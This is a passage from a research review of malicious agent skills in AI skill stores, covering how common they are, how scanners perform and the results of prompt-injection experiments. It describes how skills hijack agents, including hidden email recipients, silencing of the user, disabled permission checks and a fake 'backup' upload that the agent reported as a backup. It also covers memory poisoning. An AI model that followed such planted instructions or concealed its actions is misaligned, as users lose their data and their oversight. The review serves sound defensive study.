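The original study reported 99.6% precision for its method, and its two reviewers agreed on 94.5% of the skills they judged. It also notes that the stores removed all 157 skills after its report, but removal is weak confirmation because a store loses little by dropping a skill that a security researcher has called malicious. The two teams disagree mostly about intent, and network traffic doesn't show why an author wrote the code. Yang and colleagues' label is better for counting deliberate attacks, but the risky and suspicious skills also matter to someone deciding whether to install one.

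Others have struggled to repeat the result. For *MALSKILLS*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) could retrieve only 57 of the 157 skills, because many of the repositories were no longer available. When they ran the original team's public software on those 57, it detected 6. Some of the attackers' servers may have shut down by then, which would leave little to observe when the skills were run.

### Confirmed malicious skills in other collections

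Wang and colleagues also surveyed seven stores in about March 2026. Their detection tool links what a skill's text, code and settings do, since an attack may be spread over several files that look harmless individually. It flagged 620 of 150,108 distinct skills. Two researchers read all 620, with a third settling disagreements, and confirmed 400 as malicious, or 0.27% of the total. Nobody read the skills that the tool passed, so this figure is also a minimum. The stores had not yet responded when the paper came out.

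The share of malicious skills varied so much among the seven stores that an overall average describes none of them very well. ClawHub supplied 230 of the 400 malicious skills, about 0.6% of the skills collected from it, and a similar percentage of the skills on skills.rest were malicious. On skills.sh, the researchers confirmed only 7 out of 30,789, or 0.02%.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues report a higher confirmed share for ClawHub in early February, with 76 malicious skills out of 3,984, or 1.9%. That is still far below Koi's 12% for the same store in the same week, probably because the Snyk team didn't have time to review by hand all 534 skills (13.4%) in which its tools found at least one critical problem. The tools also flagged suspicious downloads, which fit ClawHavoc's method, in 10.9% of the store's skills, a share close to Koi's figure.

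The same report found at least one issue of any severity in 1,467 skills, or 36.8%. These issues include reading web pages that strangers can edit and having access to a bank account, both of which a legitimate skill may need. The Snyk team confirmed 76 malicious payloads, but the headline of a Snyk blog post that Holzbauer and colleagues cite says "1467 Malicious Payloads", and Wang and colleagues repeat the figure in that form.

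In *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gathered 703 malicious skills from ClawHub to test scanners. They started from public reports of attacks and searched for related uploads, so the count can't be used to estimate what share of the store's skills are malicious.

| Study and date of data | Stores | Sample | What it counts | How the researchers confirmed it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
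| Liu, Wang and colleagues, December 2025 | skills.rest, SkillsMP | 31,132 skills | Any of 14 risky patterns, whatever the intent | Classification by a model, tested on 200 hand-labelled skills | 26.1%, of which 5.2% high severity |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues, January 2026 | skills.rest, SkillsMP | 98,380 skills | Harmful behaviour with signs of intent | Test runs, then two reviewers | 157 (0.16%) |
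| Yang and colleagues, November 2026 | skills.rest, SkillsMP | The same 157 skills | Design to compromise the user | Manual review | 95 upheld |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, February 2026 | ClawHub | 3,984 skills | Malicious payload | Manual review of part of the flagged skills | 76 (1.9%) |
| Holzbauer and colleagues, March 2026 | skills.sh, SkillsDirectory, GitHub | 2,887 flagged pairs of skill and repository | Repository that looks suspicious | Comparison by a model, with 18 repositories checked by hand | 15 (0.52% of flagged pairs) |
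| Wang and colleagues, about March 2026 | Seven stores | 150,108 skills | Malicious behaviour | Two reviewers, with a third for disagreements | 400 (0.27%) |
| Guo and colleagues, 2026 | ClawHub | Reported skills and related uploads | Malicious skill | Two reviewers | 703, no share |

### The fake prerequisite

Of the 703 skills that Guo and colleagues collected, 607 (86.3%) used ClawHavoc's trick of claiming a false prerequisite, often a program with a name similar to OpenClaw's.

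The trick works because real skills have prerequisites too. A skill that edits video may well need a video program, and its instructions will then include a download. Identifying the attack requires knowing whether the task needs that program and who supplies it. The presence and wording of an installation step are not enough to tell, and the skill's other files may not show either fact.

Guo and colleagues point out that malicious code packages usually act when somebody installs or loads them, whereas a malicious skill acts while the agent is working on a task the user has requested. Reading a password can then look like part of setting up a login, and running an unknown program can look like preparing a helper. This matters for confirmation because a prompt to install a prerequisite arrives in the middle of a task the user wants finished, and refusing it appears to mean giving up the task.

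The 86.3% figure probably overstates how common the trick is among malicious skills. Two accounts published 569 of the 703 skills, and 247 were aimed at cryptocurrency users. A search that starts from publicised campaigns and follows the same accounts will mostly find more of the same campaigns. An unreported attacker with one skill under one name would have been hard to find this way.

### Data thieves and agent hijackers

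Most of the 157 skills in Liu, Chen and colleagues' study fall into two types. Data thieves fetch and run code from elsewhere, and usually collect passwords and access keys. Agent hijackers try to override the agent's instructions so that the agent itself does the attacker's work. The study counts 110 data thieves (70.1%) and 16 agent hijackers (10.2%). Another eight skills fit both types, and 23 fit neither.

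Skills combined the two methods far less often than expected by chance, and the researchers conclude that these are separate strategies. Much of that pattern comes from the actor who impersonated brands. This actor published at least 83 of the 118 skills that fetched remote code, and used one template for all of its skills.

Skills that hijack the agent are fewer, but they more directly affect whether a person gets to approve its actions. One email skill had the agent add the attacker as a hidden recipient of outgoing messages and told it not to ask the user or mention the addition. A skill for the chat service Slack barred the agent from using its tool for asking the user questions. Another presented itself as a safeguard for truthfulness and stated that its rules could not be overridden.

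Instructions like these can stop an agent from asking for confirmation out of caution, but they can't stop the program's own approval prompts. To be useful for an email, such a prompt would have to show hidden recipients. Three skills also invoked a Claude Code option that switches off the program's checks.

Later studies also found that theft is a more common aim than manipulating the agent. Wang and colleagues classed 359 of their 400 malicious skills as data theft and 26 as overriding or deceiving the agent. In Guo and colleagues' collection, only 12 of 703 skills mainly attacked the agent's goals, identity or instructions. Some of those 12 redefined the agent as an independent being with a mission to recruit other agents.

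By contrast, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found prompt injection in 91% of their 76 confirmed malicious skills. Different definitions explain most of the contradiction. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues counted any deceptive instruction outside the skill's stated purpose as prompt injection and could place a skill in several categories, while Guo and colleagues gave each skill one main behaviour. Attackers seem to manipulate the agent mostly to get malware installed, and rarely as the main goal.

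The surveys may also miss skills that hijack an agent more often than skills that steal data. Stolen data has to leave the computer, which a test run can record, but an agent that gives slanted advice leaves no such trace. Some skill authors also hide instructions from human readers, as VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) describes. It was published in October as part of a series for which the company analysed 35,878 submitted skills. Because submissions differ from a store's full catalogue, the analysis doesn't give a rate for any one store. But every confirmed count above depends at some point on a person reading the skill, so hidden instructions would lower all of them.

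### Copies and deleted skills

Many of the malicious skills in these collections are copies of one another under different names. Yang and colleagues compared the files in Guo and colleagues' 703 skills and found only 193 different packages. They upheld 148 of these as malicious and reclassified 19 as benign. Wang and colleagues recovered 597 reported skills from an archive of ClawHub, and only 100 were left after they removed identical copies.

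Whether to count the copies depends on the purpose. A user might come across any of the 703 listings, so the risk to users depends on all of them. The count without exact copies, 148, is closer to the number of separate attacks, but it is still too high if one attacker wrote several versions. For example, the 85 brand skills shared most of their text but are counted separately because each named a different company.

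The surveys' percentages are harder to compare because they treat duplicate skills differently. Liu, Wang and colleagues removed duplicates before calculating the share of malicious skills, as did Wang and colleagues. The Snyk team counted republished copies, which raises its percentage if attackers republish skills more than honest authors do.

Surveys may also undercount malicious skills because some have been deleted. By the time Liu, Wang and colleagues made their survey, 7,353 of the skills in their first crawl (17.3%) had disappeared. They suspect that a disproportionate number of these were malicious, because stores and users remove bad skills once they notice them. That is plausible, but skills also disappear for ordinary reasons. Holzbauer and colleagues found 21,800 store listings that pointed to skills no longer in their repositories, and attributed this to changes in how the repositories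 were organised. Nobody can inspect most of the missing skills, so the size of any undercount is unknown.

The Snyk team avoided the problem on ClawHub by using a historical copy that included every skill the store had ever hosted. Its 1.9% figure therefore covers everything uploaded up to early February, not what a visitor would have found on a given day.

All these figures also go out of date quickly. When Liu, Chen and colleagues repeated their crawl later in 2026, they found 12.6 times as many skills as in January.

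### Skills and installs

The danger depends on where a store's malicious skills rank, because people search for a task, look at the top results and install what others seem to have installed. If one skill in a thousand were malicious, someone who picked ten at random would have about a 1% chance of getting a malicious one, but the risk for someone choosing from the top results could be higher or lower.

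Most skills have few users. Holzbauer and colleagues had scan results for 62,219 skills on skills.sh, of which 755 (1.2%) had more than 1,000 installs. Scanners flagged 16.2% of these popular skills, not much below the 19.3% for the store as a whole. Both percentages count scanner warnings, not confirmed attacks.

The evidence on confirmed attacks is thinner and mixed. The Snyk team found no critical problems in the 100 most-used skills on skills.sh in February 2026, and the fake cryptocurrency skills on ClawHub averaged only about 18 downloads. Five months later, however, the Paperclip clones reached the top ten of the trending list on skills.sh. One clone with thousands of users can do more damage than hundreds of uploads that nobody opens, but the surveys count each skill equally. None of them corrects for this by weighting its confirmed malicious skills by installs, and the Snyk team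 warns that publishers can inflate install counts.

A count of malicious skills also leaves out harmless ones that an attacker could take over. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills on skills.sh and SkillsDirectory whose listings pointed to seven abandoned repositories under account names that anyone could have re-registered. The researchers reserved those names to keep attackers out. On skills.sh, the typical one of these skills had 25 downloads, and the most popular had 2,032.

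## Tests of the scanners that stores rely on

ClawHub lists about 85,000 skills, too many for people to read, so like several other stores, it leaves most of the checking to scanners. In 2026, several research groups tested how often those scanners are right.

### Rules, language models and auditing agents

The simplest scanners search a skill's files for fixed patterns, such as a command that downloads and runs a program, or code that opens a password file. ClawHub's own moderation engine works this way and takes about a twentieth of a second per skill. A rule finds only what its author anticipated and can't account for why a skill needs a password.

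A second kind of scanner adds a language model to the rules. In Cisco's Skill Scanner, the model reads the skill's contents and can add findings or raise their severity, but it can't remove anything a rule has found. NVIDIA's SkillSpector also has a model review all the findings, including those from rules, and discard the ones it can't confirm, so the model can make the scanner more lenient.

The third kind of scanner is an agent that audits the skill. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard opens and searches the files, compares the code with the behaviour described in SKILL.md, and then reviews its own findings. Skill-vetter, a community tool, is itself a skill, with instructions for a coding agent to read every file and judge whether the requested permissions fit the audited skill's stated purpose.

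ClawHub uses one scanner of each kind: its own rules, SkillSpector and AI-Infra-Guard. SkillMD, a smaller store, runs Skill Scanner, SkillSpector and its own rule-based review. The store skills.sh relies on three outside services from Gen Digital, Snyk and Socket, whose inner workings are not public. SkillsMP and skills.rest have no scanner.

ClawHub has also used VirusTotal, which passes files to about seventy antivirus engines and looks mainly for known malware. According to *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), in May 2026 the store used a language model, usually GPT-5.5, to combine the scanners' results into a final verdict of clean, suspicious or malicious for each skill.

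### Six scanners on 1,477 skills

In November 2026 Yang and colleagues tested four scanners that stores use and two community tools, all with public source code. They used 886 malicious and 591 benign skills. (Their abstract gives the total as 1,147, but their counts add up to 1,477.) Only 243 of the malicious skills came from real stores. Other researchers had built the rest as test cases.

The team tried three language models with each scanner that needs one. The table shows the model that gave each scanner its highest F1 score, which combines the share of malicious skills caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

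| Scanner | Kind | Used by | Malicious skills missed | Benign skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own engine | Rules | ClawHub | 92.6% | 0% |
| skillscan-security | Rules | No store | 14.9% | 50.4% |
| Skill Scanner | Rules and model | SkillMD | 4.9% | 17.8% |
| SkillSpector | Rules and model | ClawHub, SkillMD | 5.8% | 22.2% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Agent | ClawHub | 13.9% | 8.5% |
| skill-vetter | Agent | No store | 7.0% | 6.3% |

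Skill-vetter had the best overall score, and Skill Scanner had the best score among the scanners in use at any store. Skill Scanner caught 21 more malicious skills than skill-vetter but flagged 68 more benign ones.

ClawHub's engine runs alongside other scanners, so its 92.6% miss rate is not the miss rate of the store as a whole. The researchers also counted only the engine's "malicious" verdicts as detections, not its "suspicious" ones.

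Cost doesn't explain why stores use weaker scanners. At the prices the researchers used, checking all of ClawHub once would cost about $100 with skill-vetter and its best model, Qwen3.6, and about $47,000 with the less accurate combination of AI-Infra-Guard and GPT-5.4.

### How results change with the model and the test set

A scanner's accuracy depends heavily on the model it uses. With GPT-5.4, SkillSpector missed 5.8% of malicious skills and flagged 22.2% of benign ones. With Qwen3.6, it missed 31.3% and flagged 7.0%. A more expensive model was not always better. With GPT-5.4, Skill-vetter caught slightly more malicious skills than with Qwen3.6, but it flagged 30.8% of benign ones.

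In *SkillProbe*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) had eight models audit the 20 most-downloaded skills on ClawHub. Claude Sonnet 4.6 withheld full approval from 45% of them and GPT-5.2-Codex from 5%. Nobody had labelled these skills by hand, so the test doesn't show which model was more accurate.

A scanner can give different verdicts on the same skill even when it uses the same model. Yang and colleagues ran each model-based scanner three times with Qwen3.6. On skills from the collection of 157 that an earlier study had confirmed as malicious, AI-Infra-Guard's verdict changed for 64.3% and SkillSpector's for 57.4%. Overall scores changed much less because changes in opposite directions largely offset each other, but that does little to help a user who sees one verdict on one skill.

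The largest test is MalSkillBench, in which Guo and colleagues ran nine tools in 12 configurations on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 of the most-downloaded skills on ClawHub. A language model wrote most of the malicious skills, and the team kept only those whose harmful behaviour it could confirm in a test run. A scanner from the software company Sentry did best overall, missing 1.6% of the malicious skills and flagging 23.4% of the popular ones. Cisco's Skill Scanner flagged 36.6% of the popular skills, about twice its rate in the November study. Snyk's scanner, one of those on skills.sh, flagged only 2.1% of them but missed 71.3% of the malicious skills.

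VirusTotal's detection rate depended heavily on which skills it was tested on. It caught 21.6% of all the malicious skills in the benchmark but 87.9% of the 703 that came from ClawHub. Most of those 703 delivered malware through a false prerequisite, and VirusTotal caught nearly all of the malware skills. It caught three of the 33 real skills that mainly stole credentials. A store that judged VirusTotal by past attacks alone would consider it one of the best scanners available, and would be badly exposed if attackers changed their approach.

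Most scanners did worse when the harm was in the written instructions than when it was in code. AI-Infra-Guard caught 99.2% of attacks carried by code but 74.8% of those carried by instructions alone. It caught only 35.8% of skills that put biased or false content into the agent's answers. The money-radar skill did something close to this with its financial advice.

The same team also tested 11 older security tools, some built to scan code packages and others to detect prompt injection. Each missed most malicious skills or flagged a very large share of the benign ones, and one flagged every skill in the benchmark. Requiring two tools to agree reduced false alarms but usually eliminated most of the correct detections too.

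### Why scanners flag honest skills

Yang and colleagues read 2,790 findings behind the false alarms in their test. The largest group, 36%, concerned access to passwords, keys or local settings. One skill that makes phone calls for the user was flagged for sending its access key to the service that issued it, which is how logging in normally works. Another 9% concerned installing software. Scanners should therefore check whether a sensitive step serves the skill's stated purpose, who receives the data and whether the user would expect it.

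Another 19% concerned code that an outsider might be able to exploit. An attacker could control the input in only 1% of these cases. In the rest, the code used local data or the scanner had misread the text, such as by treating an example in the documentation as a live command. Scanners would raise fewer false alarms if they confirmed that flagged text does what the rule is meant to detect.

Some findings were accurate but not evidence of malice. SkillSpector flagged a trading skill because it didn't warn of risks or ask for confirmation before live trades. A user would want to know that, and a store could report it as a weakness without calling the skill malicious. Scanners also flagged skills that they couldn't read in full. The researchers recommend reporting those results as uncertain, so that an incomplete scan counts as neither a pass nor proof of harm.

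### Recognised attacks that scanners let through

Rule-based scanners mostly missed attacks because no rule matched them. Broader rules are a poor remedy, since many of the same patterns appear in legitimate skills.

Scanners with a language model failed differently, often identifying the malicious content at some stage but still not blocking the skill. This happened in 64% to 90% of their misses, depending on the scanner. Skill-vetter detected the attack in 151 of its 177 misses. In 92 of these, it let the skill pass because the package contained no program that carried out the harmful instructions. But the agent acts on a skill's instructions, so a scanner needs to assess what would happen if the agent followed them.

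In 19 other cases, skill-vetter advised the user to remove or check a dangerous step before installing the skill, instead of rejecting it. This leaves that work to a user who may have read only the verdict. AI-Infra-Guard dismissed a relevant finding in 324 of its 412 misses, in one case because it treated SKILL.md as a trusted source of instructions.

The researchers recommend checking a finding again before a model dismisses it, and having a model separately read all the code and instructions. They also suggest letting a model judge whether the findings justify blocking the skill, because fixed severity scores can understate a threat.

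They tested some of this advice by adding two passages of guidance to skill-vetter. On fresh MalSkillBench skills, with GPT-5.4, average false alarms fell from about 66 to 9 out of 150, and misses fell from about 11 to 6. Average F1 scores improved in eight of nine combinations of model and test set. Some of the errors therefore come from how people instruct the models, which is easy to change.

### What an alarm means in a large store

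If malicious skills are rare, most of a scanner's alarms can be false even when its error rates are low. Suppose a store has 100,000 skills and 160 are malicious, in line with the 0.16% confirmed in one large survey. With its 7.0% miss rate, skill-vetter would catch about 149 of them. With its 6.3% false-alarm rate, it would also flag about 6,290 of the 99,840 benign skills, so only about 2.3% of its alarms would be correct.

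In general, if *p* is the malicious share of the store, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then:

share of alarms that are right = *p*(1 − *m*) / [*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*]

In the November test, 60% of the skills were malicious (*p* = 60%), and about 96% of skill-vetter's alarms were right. If *p* were 1.9%, the share that Snyk's researchers confirmed as malicious on ClawHub in February, about 22% of its alarms would be right. For half the alarms to be right in the 100,000-skill store, the scanner could flag no more than about one benign skill in 670.

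A user would learn more from a pass than from an alarm. About 11 malicious skills would remain among the roughly 93,600 that passed, so the chance that a randomly chosen skill is malicious would fall from 1 in 625 before scanning to about 1 in 8,400 after a pass.

All of this assumes that the two error rates hold in a real store. They may not, because they come from a test set with a very different mix of skills. NVIDIA's scanner, SkillSpector, advised against installing 45.8% of ClawHub's skills and reported at least a low-risk finding for 91.4%, but its false-alarm rate in the November test was never above 22.2%. No manual review suggests that close to half of ClawHub's skills are malicious, so most of the warnings against installation are false alarms if users take them as accusations. The "Do not install" label is confusing because the findings are advisory and often reflect how much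 damage a skill could do, according to Koc and colleagues, who work for OpenClaw and NVIDIA.

False-alarm rates can also be lower in practice than in tests. MalSkills, the detection tool that Wang and colleagues built, flagged 5% of benign skills in a test of 200. At that rate it would have raised about 7,500 false alarms in their survey of seven stores, but it raised 220, and 65% of its alarms were correct. The benign skills in the test were popular ones, which may perform more sensitive operations than a typical skill.

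Miss rates vary just as much. On a benchmark not used in the original test, skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 missed about 109 of 154 malicious skills, or 71%, compared with 7.0% in the original test. *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested skill-vetter with a small model that fits on local hardware, and it flagged 51.1% of MalSkillBench's benign skills. The 2.3% in the worked example illustrates how rarity affects alarms, but it is not a forecast for any particular store.

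### What the scanners left in the stores

Results from live stores avoid some of these problems, but researchers need another way to tell which skills are harmful. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, compared three scanners' results for 61,990 skills on ClawHub in June and found that the scanners disagreed on 23,702, or 38%. Two reviewers then judged 180 skills without seeing the scanners' output. The scanners caught between 22% and 61% of the skills that the reviewers thought needed human attention.

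Those rates aren't comparable with the November results, because the reviewers were looking for any definite concern about privacy, money or similar matters, which a skill could raise without being malicious. The sample also came from only 276 skills whose exact files the researchers could verify. The sample is still a useful check of ClawHub's own scan results against human judgement.

Koc and colleagues found even less overlap in ClawHub's results from the end of May. Only 468 of 67,453 skills were flagged by all three scanners they compared, and a single scanner accounted for 81.9% of the flagged skills. Of the 206 skills that the store ultimately classified as malicious, VirusTotal had flagged 150 and SkillSpector 14.

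They argue that a store should expect this from tools that inspect different things, and that it should use several. That is reasonable, since an antivirus engine and a tool that reads instructions ought to catch different attacks. But a language model gave the final verdict after receiving the scanners' output, so the comparison can't show which scanner was right. Xiong and Zhang conclude that even a majority vote among scanners can't replace human judgement.

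Wang and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that scanners miss malicious skills in practice. Of the 400 malicious skills they confirmed, 262 were in three stores that already scanned their listings (ClawHub, Skills Directory and skills.sh). Nobody had publicly reported these skills. Malicious skills made up about 0.26% of the listings collected from those three stores and 0.22% from the other four.

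Scanning may still have helped, since attackers had concentrated on ClawHub and the study didn't count the skills that scanners had already kept out. Without that count, the 262 can't be used to calculate a miss rate. They do show that a listing in a store with scanners doesn't prove that a skill is safe.

### Content that arrives after the scan

A scan before installation covers the files that exist at that moment. Many skills also depend on outside material, such as a web page of instructions, a program downloaded during setup, or a code package that updates itself. If that material changes, the skill can behave differently even though its own files stay the same.

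Security researchers call this a gap between the time of check and the time of use. AIR's test skill exploited that gap, and even a perfectly accurate scanner would have passed the skill's files.

Rescanning a skill after each update helps when its own files change. Scanning the pages it links to would also catch material that is already harmful, but those pages could change later. Downloaded programs raise a similar problem. Wang and colleagues found that many of their false alarms were legitimate skills with risky-looking installation steps, and that judging those steps often required inspecting the program being downloaded.

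A store could require authors to include everything a skill needs and then apply its verdict only to those exact files. This would work for a skill that summarises spreadsheets, but not for one meant to read current web pages or incoming email, because that content is different every time.

Ou and colleagues do not intend their scanner to detect behaviour that appears only at run time, and they describe this as a general limit of auditing files without running them. Koc and colleagues likewise say that none of the three scanners they compared fully observes what an agent does when it uses a skill. Running a skill in a closed environment before publication reveals more, but only for the tasks and outside content used in that run. Anything the skill loads later has to be checked when the agent reads it or is about to act on it.

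## Experiments on indirect prompt injection through skills and outside content

When an agent reads new material during a task, the first safeguard is the model itself, which may recognise a hostile instruction and not follow it. In experiments since October 2025, models have done this anywhere from about one time in five to nearly every time, depending on the model, where the instruction appears and how much work the attacker has put into it.

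### Three routes into the agent

A hostile instruction can reach an agent that uses skills in three ways:

- The skill's own text contains it, because an attacker wrote or altered the skill.
- An honest skill fetches it, as when a spreadsheet skill opens a file in which a stranger has planted an instruction.
- The agent finds it elsewhere, and an installed skill supplies the power to carry it out. Suppose a user has a skill for sending email and asks the agent an unrelated question. A web page that the agent reads contains an instruction to forward the user's messages, and the agent uses the email skill to do it.

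In the email example, the skill is harmless and unrelated to the web page, so scanning it before installation would find nothing. The user's protection depends on what the agent is allowed to do with email and whether it must ask before sending.

All three routes work because the model receives the user's request, the skill's instructions and any outside content as one stream of text, and has to judge from wording and context which parts to act on.

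Developers have tried to separate outside content from instructions by marking that content or by training models to ignore instructions inside it. This suits emails and web pages but not skill files, which are made of instructions. Stricter designs use the user's request to fix the agent's permitted steps in advance. Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) point out in *Skill-Inject* that these designs don't suit skills either, because people install skills to add steps they didn't spell out.

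### Instructions that persist in memory

Many agents keep notes between sessions, such as a user's preferences or a project's working rules. Memory poisoning occurs when an agent saves a hostile instruction in those notes. The instruction can then return in a later session, possibly with nothing to show that it came from a stranger. Tencent (2026), which makes one of ClawHub's scanners, lists tampering with session memory among the ways a skill can attack.

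In a blog post on three papers about stored injections, Vaughan (2026) identifies this lasting storage as the main reason the attacks are more powerful. A stored instruction has a new chance to work in every session, while one on a web page may have only one. The agent itself preserves the text and can spread it further.

Memory also makes confirmation less useful. A user has little reason to refuse a small change to a notes file, and when the harmful action comes up for confirmation days later, the user no longer sees the page that caused it. Deleting a malicious skill may not help if its instructions remain in the notes, as with the self-reinstalling skill that Zenity found.

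Codex's command-line agent limits the damage by default because, according to Vaughan, it can write only inside the current project folder and has no network access. An instruction saved in that folder could still affect a later session, but the agent couldn't send anything out while the network stayed blocked.

### A PowerPoint skill with a false backup

*Agent Skills Enable a New Class of Realistic and Trivially Simple Prompt Injections* (Schmotz, Abdelnabi and Andriushchenko, 2025) appeared in the month that Anthropic introduced skills and showed how an ordinary approval could also allow a harmful step. The researchers added an instruction to Anthropic's own skill for editing PowerPoint files, telling the agent to back up each finished presentation with a script. The script uploaded the presentation to an outside server.

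The researchers then asked Claude Code to change a slide. It requested permission to run Python commands, which slide editing normally requires, and they chose the option not to be asked again. The upload also ran as a Python command, so Claude Code did not ask for permission again. In its final summary, it described the upload as a backup.

Network restrictions in Claude's web version blocked the same skill's upload. But after the researchers adapted the attack, Claude's answer included a link that would have disclosed a password from the slides if the user had opened it.

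This demonstration used one skill, so it gives no success rate. It also assumed that the user hadn't read every file in the skill and had granted a standing permission. A user who approved each command separately would have had another chance to refuse, but the approval prompt would have shown what looked like a backup script.

### Skill-Inject's 202 tests

Skill-Inject, published in February 2026, measured the problem on a larger scale. Its 202 tests each pair a realistic task with one of 23 skills that contain a hostile instruction. In 76 of them, the instruction is one no agent should ever follow, such as to wipe the user's files or encrypt them for ransom.

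In the other 126 tests, the harm depends on the circumstances. Copying documents to a server is sensible if the user's company runs it, but theft if an attacker does. The researchers therefore ran these tests under three conditions: with no rule about the action, with a rule in the system prompt that allowed it, and with a rule that forbade it.

With no rule, agents followed from 41% (Claude Haiku 4.5) to 79% (Gemini 3 Flash) of the instructions. The "up to 80%" in the paper's abstract seems to come from these tests. That makes it a poor headline figure, because the researchers call the cases ambiguous. An agent without a rule could reasonably have made the backup.

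The rule forbidding the action cut the share of instructions followed, averaged over three models, from 46.8% to 26.1%, so agents still took a prohibited action about a quarter of the time. With the rule allowing the action, the average fell slightly from 46.8% to 43.1% instead of rising, probably because Claude models often became more cautious even when the rule gave permission. Models that screened the skills before use approved between 88% and 99% of unaltered skills and caught most of the altered ones, but many also rejected a skill when a rule explicitly authorised the added step.

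The next table covers the plainly harmful instructions. For the last column, the researchers placed each instruction at five points in the skill file and counted it if the agent followed it at least once.

| Model | Followed in a single run | Followed in at least one of five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.5% | 8.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.9% | 19.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.3% | 38.9% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 42.7% | 61.1% |
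| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.7% | 63.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3% | 66.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2% | 72.2% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 68.3% | 75.0% |

The two columns use different sets of instructions, so the differences between them are approximate. For most models, though, a single run clearly understates what an attacker could achieve with a few tries. Where the harmful instruction appeared in the file mattered much more than the task the user had set. Larger models weren't reliably safer. Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three Claude models, followed the fewest harmful instructions, and Sonnet 4.5 followed more than five times as many.

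Agents were also more likely to carry out an attack when the harmful part was in a script. They carried out 71.8% of the context-dependent attacks that used a script, compared with 53.8% of those written directly into the skill file. For the plainly harmful attacks, the figures were 62.8% and 53.7%. The model often ran the script without reading it first.

These results are too pessimistic as a guide to the present because every model in the table is at least several months out of date. They are also too optimistic because the attacks were simple, and Schmotz and colleagues expect that an attacker who tailored one to a particular agent and task might succeed much more often. The benchmark also records only what agents did, so it doesn't measure how many of the actions a user would have refused.

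### How a description sways the agent

Agents choose skills largely by their descriptions, so Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026), in *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, tested whether wording alone could influence that choice. They took 100 of the top-listed skills on ClawHub, from five categories including email, travel and tax, and made four copies of each. Each copy worked exactly like the original but had one extra sentence in its description, which exaggerated the skill's abilities, urged the agent to use it, presented it as actively maintained or vouched for its security.

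An agent then received a task that suited the skill and had to choose between the original and one of the copies. Each model completed 2,000 trials, with five tasks for each of the 400 copies. On average, the four models chose the copy 77.6% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Exaggeration and urging had the strongest effect, but unsupported claims about maintenance and security also had an effect.

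The copies were harmless, and the agent had only two skills to choose from. A search in a real store returns many more, which could make one sentence matter less. The bias appeared in all four models tested (GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5, Gemma 4 and Qwen3), but the study doesn't show how Claude models would choose. If an agent searches a store and installs skills for the user, it could pick a stranger's skill because of a boast the user never sees.

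Search results could also be influenced. Saha and colleagues added short passages to skill files and scored the files with a formula modelled on ClawHub's, which counts both downloads and relevance. The altered versions beat the baseline in 74.1% of cases.

A description can also affect what the agent does once it has loaded the skill. In Skill-Inject, adding a sentence to the description raised the average share of hostile instructions that agents followed from 38.7% to 52.8%. When a rule forbade the action, the same addition raised the share from 26.1% to 43.7%. The 2025 PowerPoint experiment had found no difference between an instruction in the description and one in the body, but it tested only one skill.

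### Trajectory Labs' browser test, July 2026

The best results so far come from a test of outside content, not skill files. Anthropic commissioned the test from the evaluation company Trajectory Labs and published the results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The test used the versions of Claude Code and Codex current on 17 July, and both worked through the same browser connection, which Trajectory Labs had built.

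Trajectory Labs ran each of the 72 scenarios 10 times, for 720 attempts per model and setting. An attack counted as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm in real use, such as a leak of sensitive data, financial fraud or the theft of login details.

| Program and model | Permission setting | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0% for each model |
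| Claude Code with Anthropic's latest models | No permission checks | 0.09% on average |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Auto-review | 5.83% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Full access | 19.03% |

Claude's auto mode and Codex's Auto-review are both forms of automatic review. Auto-review cut successful attacks on Codex by about 70%. The test can't show how much auto mode adds for Claude, because the models resisted almost every attack without it. If the 0.09% attack success rate covers the same three models, it amounts to about two successes in 2,160 attempts.

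The 720 attempts consisted of ten runs of each of 72 scenarios, and runs of the same scenario aren't independent attacks. Counting each scenario once, zero successes out of 72 is compatible with up to about 4% of similar scenarios being dangerous, at 95% confidence. If all 720 attempts had been independent, the upper limit on the true success rate would be about 0.4%.

Anthropic paid for the test and had an obvious interest in the comparison with OpenAI. The design reduces this concern, because Trajectory Labs withheld the scenarios from Anthropic and ran GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting. OpenAI's own tests found a similar weakness, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). GPT-5.6 resisted hostile instructions well when they came directly through chat, but less well when they came through tools and outside content.

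The tests didn't cover either company's full product, because the shared browser connection left out the protections that Anthropic and OpenAI build into their own browser extensions. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

IssueTrojanBench, a test published the same month by Singh, Yang and Chen, had a much worse outcome. It puts malicious requests in issues, the written bug reports and change requests that developers give to coding agents. Vaughan (2026) reports that 66.5% of the malicious requests got past every safeguard in Cursor, Claude Code and Codex Desktop across 4,176 runs. The model's own refusal was the main protection, and the surrounding program added less.

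Part of the difference is probably that an agent browsing the web has no general reason to follow instructions on a page, whereas an issue describes work that somebody wants done. An issue resembles a skill file in this respect, so Trajectory Labs' result of zero is weak evidence that the same Claude models would resist a malicious skill.

### Results for newer models

Newer models have superseded Fable 5, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol since July. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September and published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) on 9 November.

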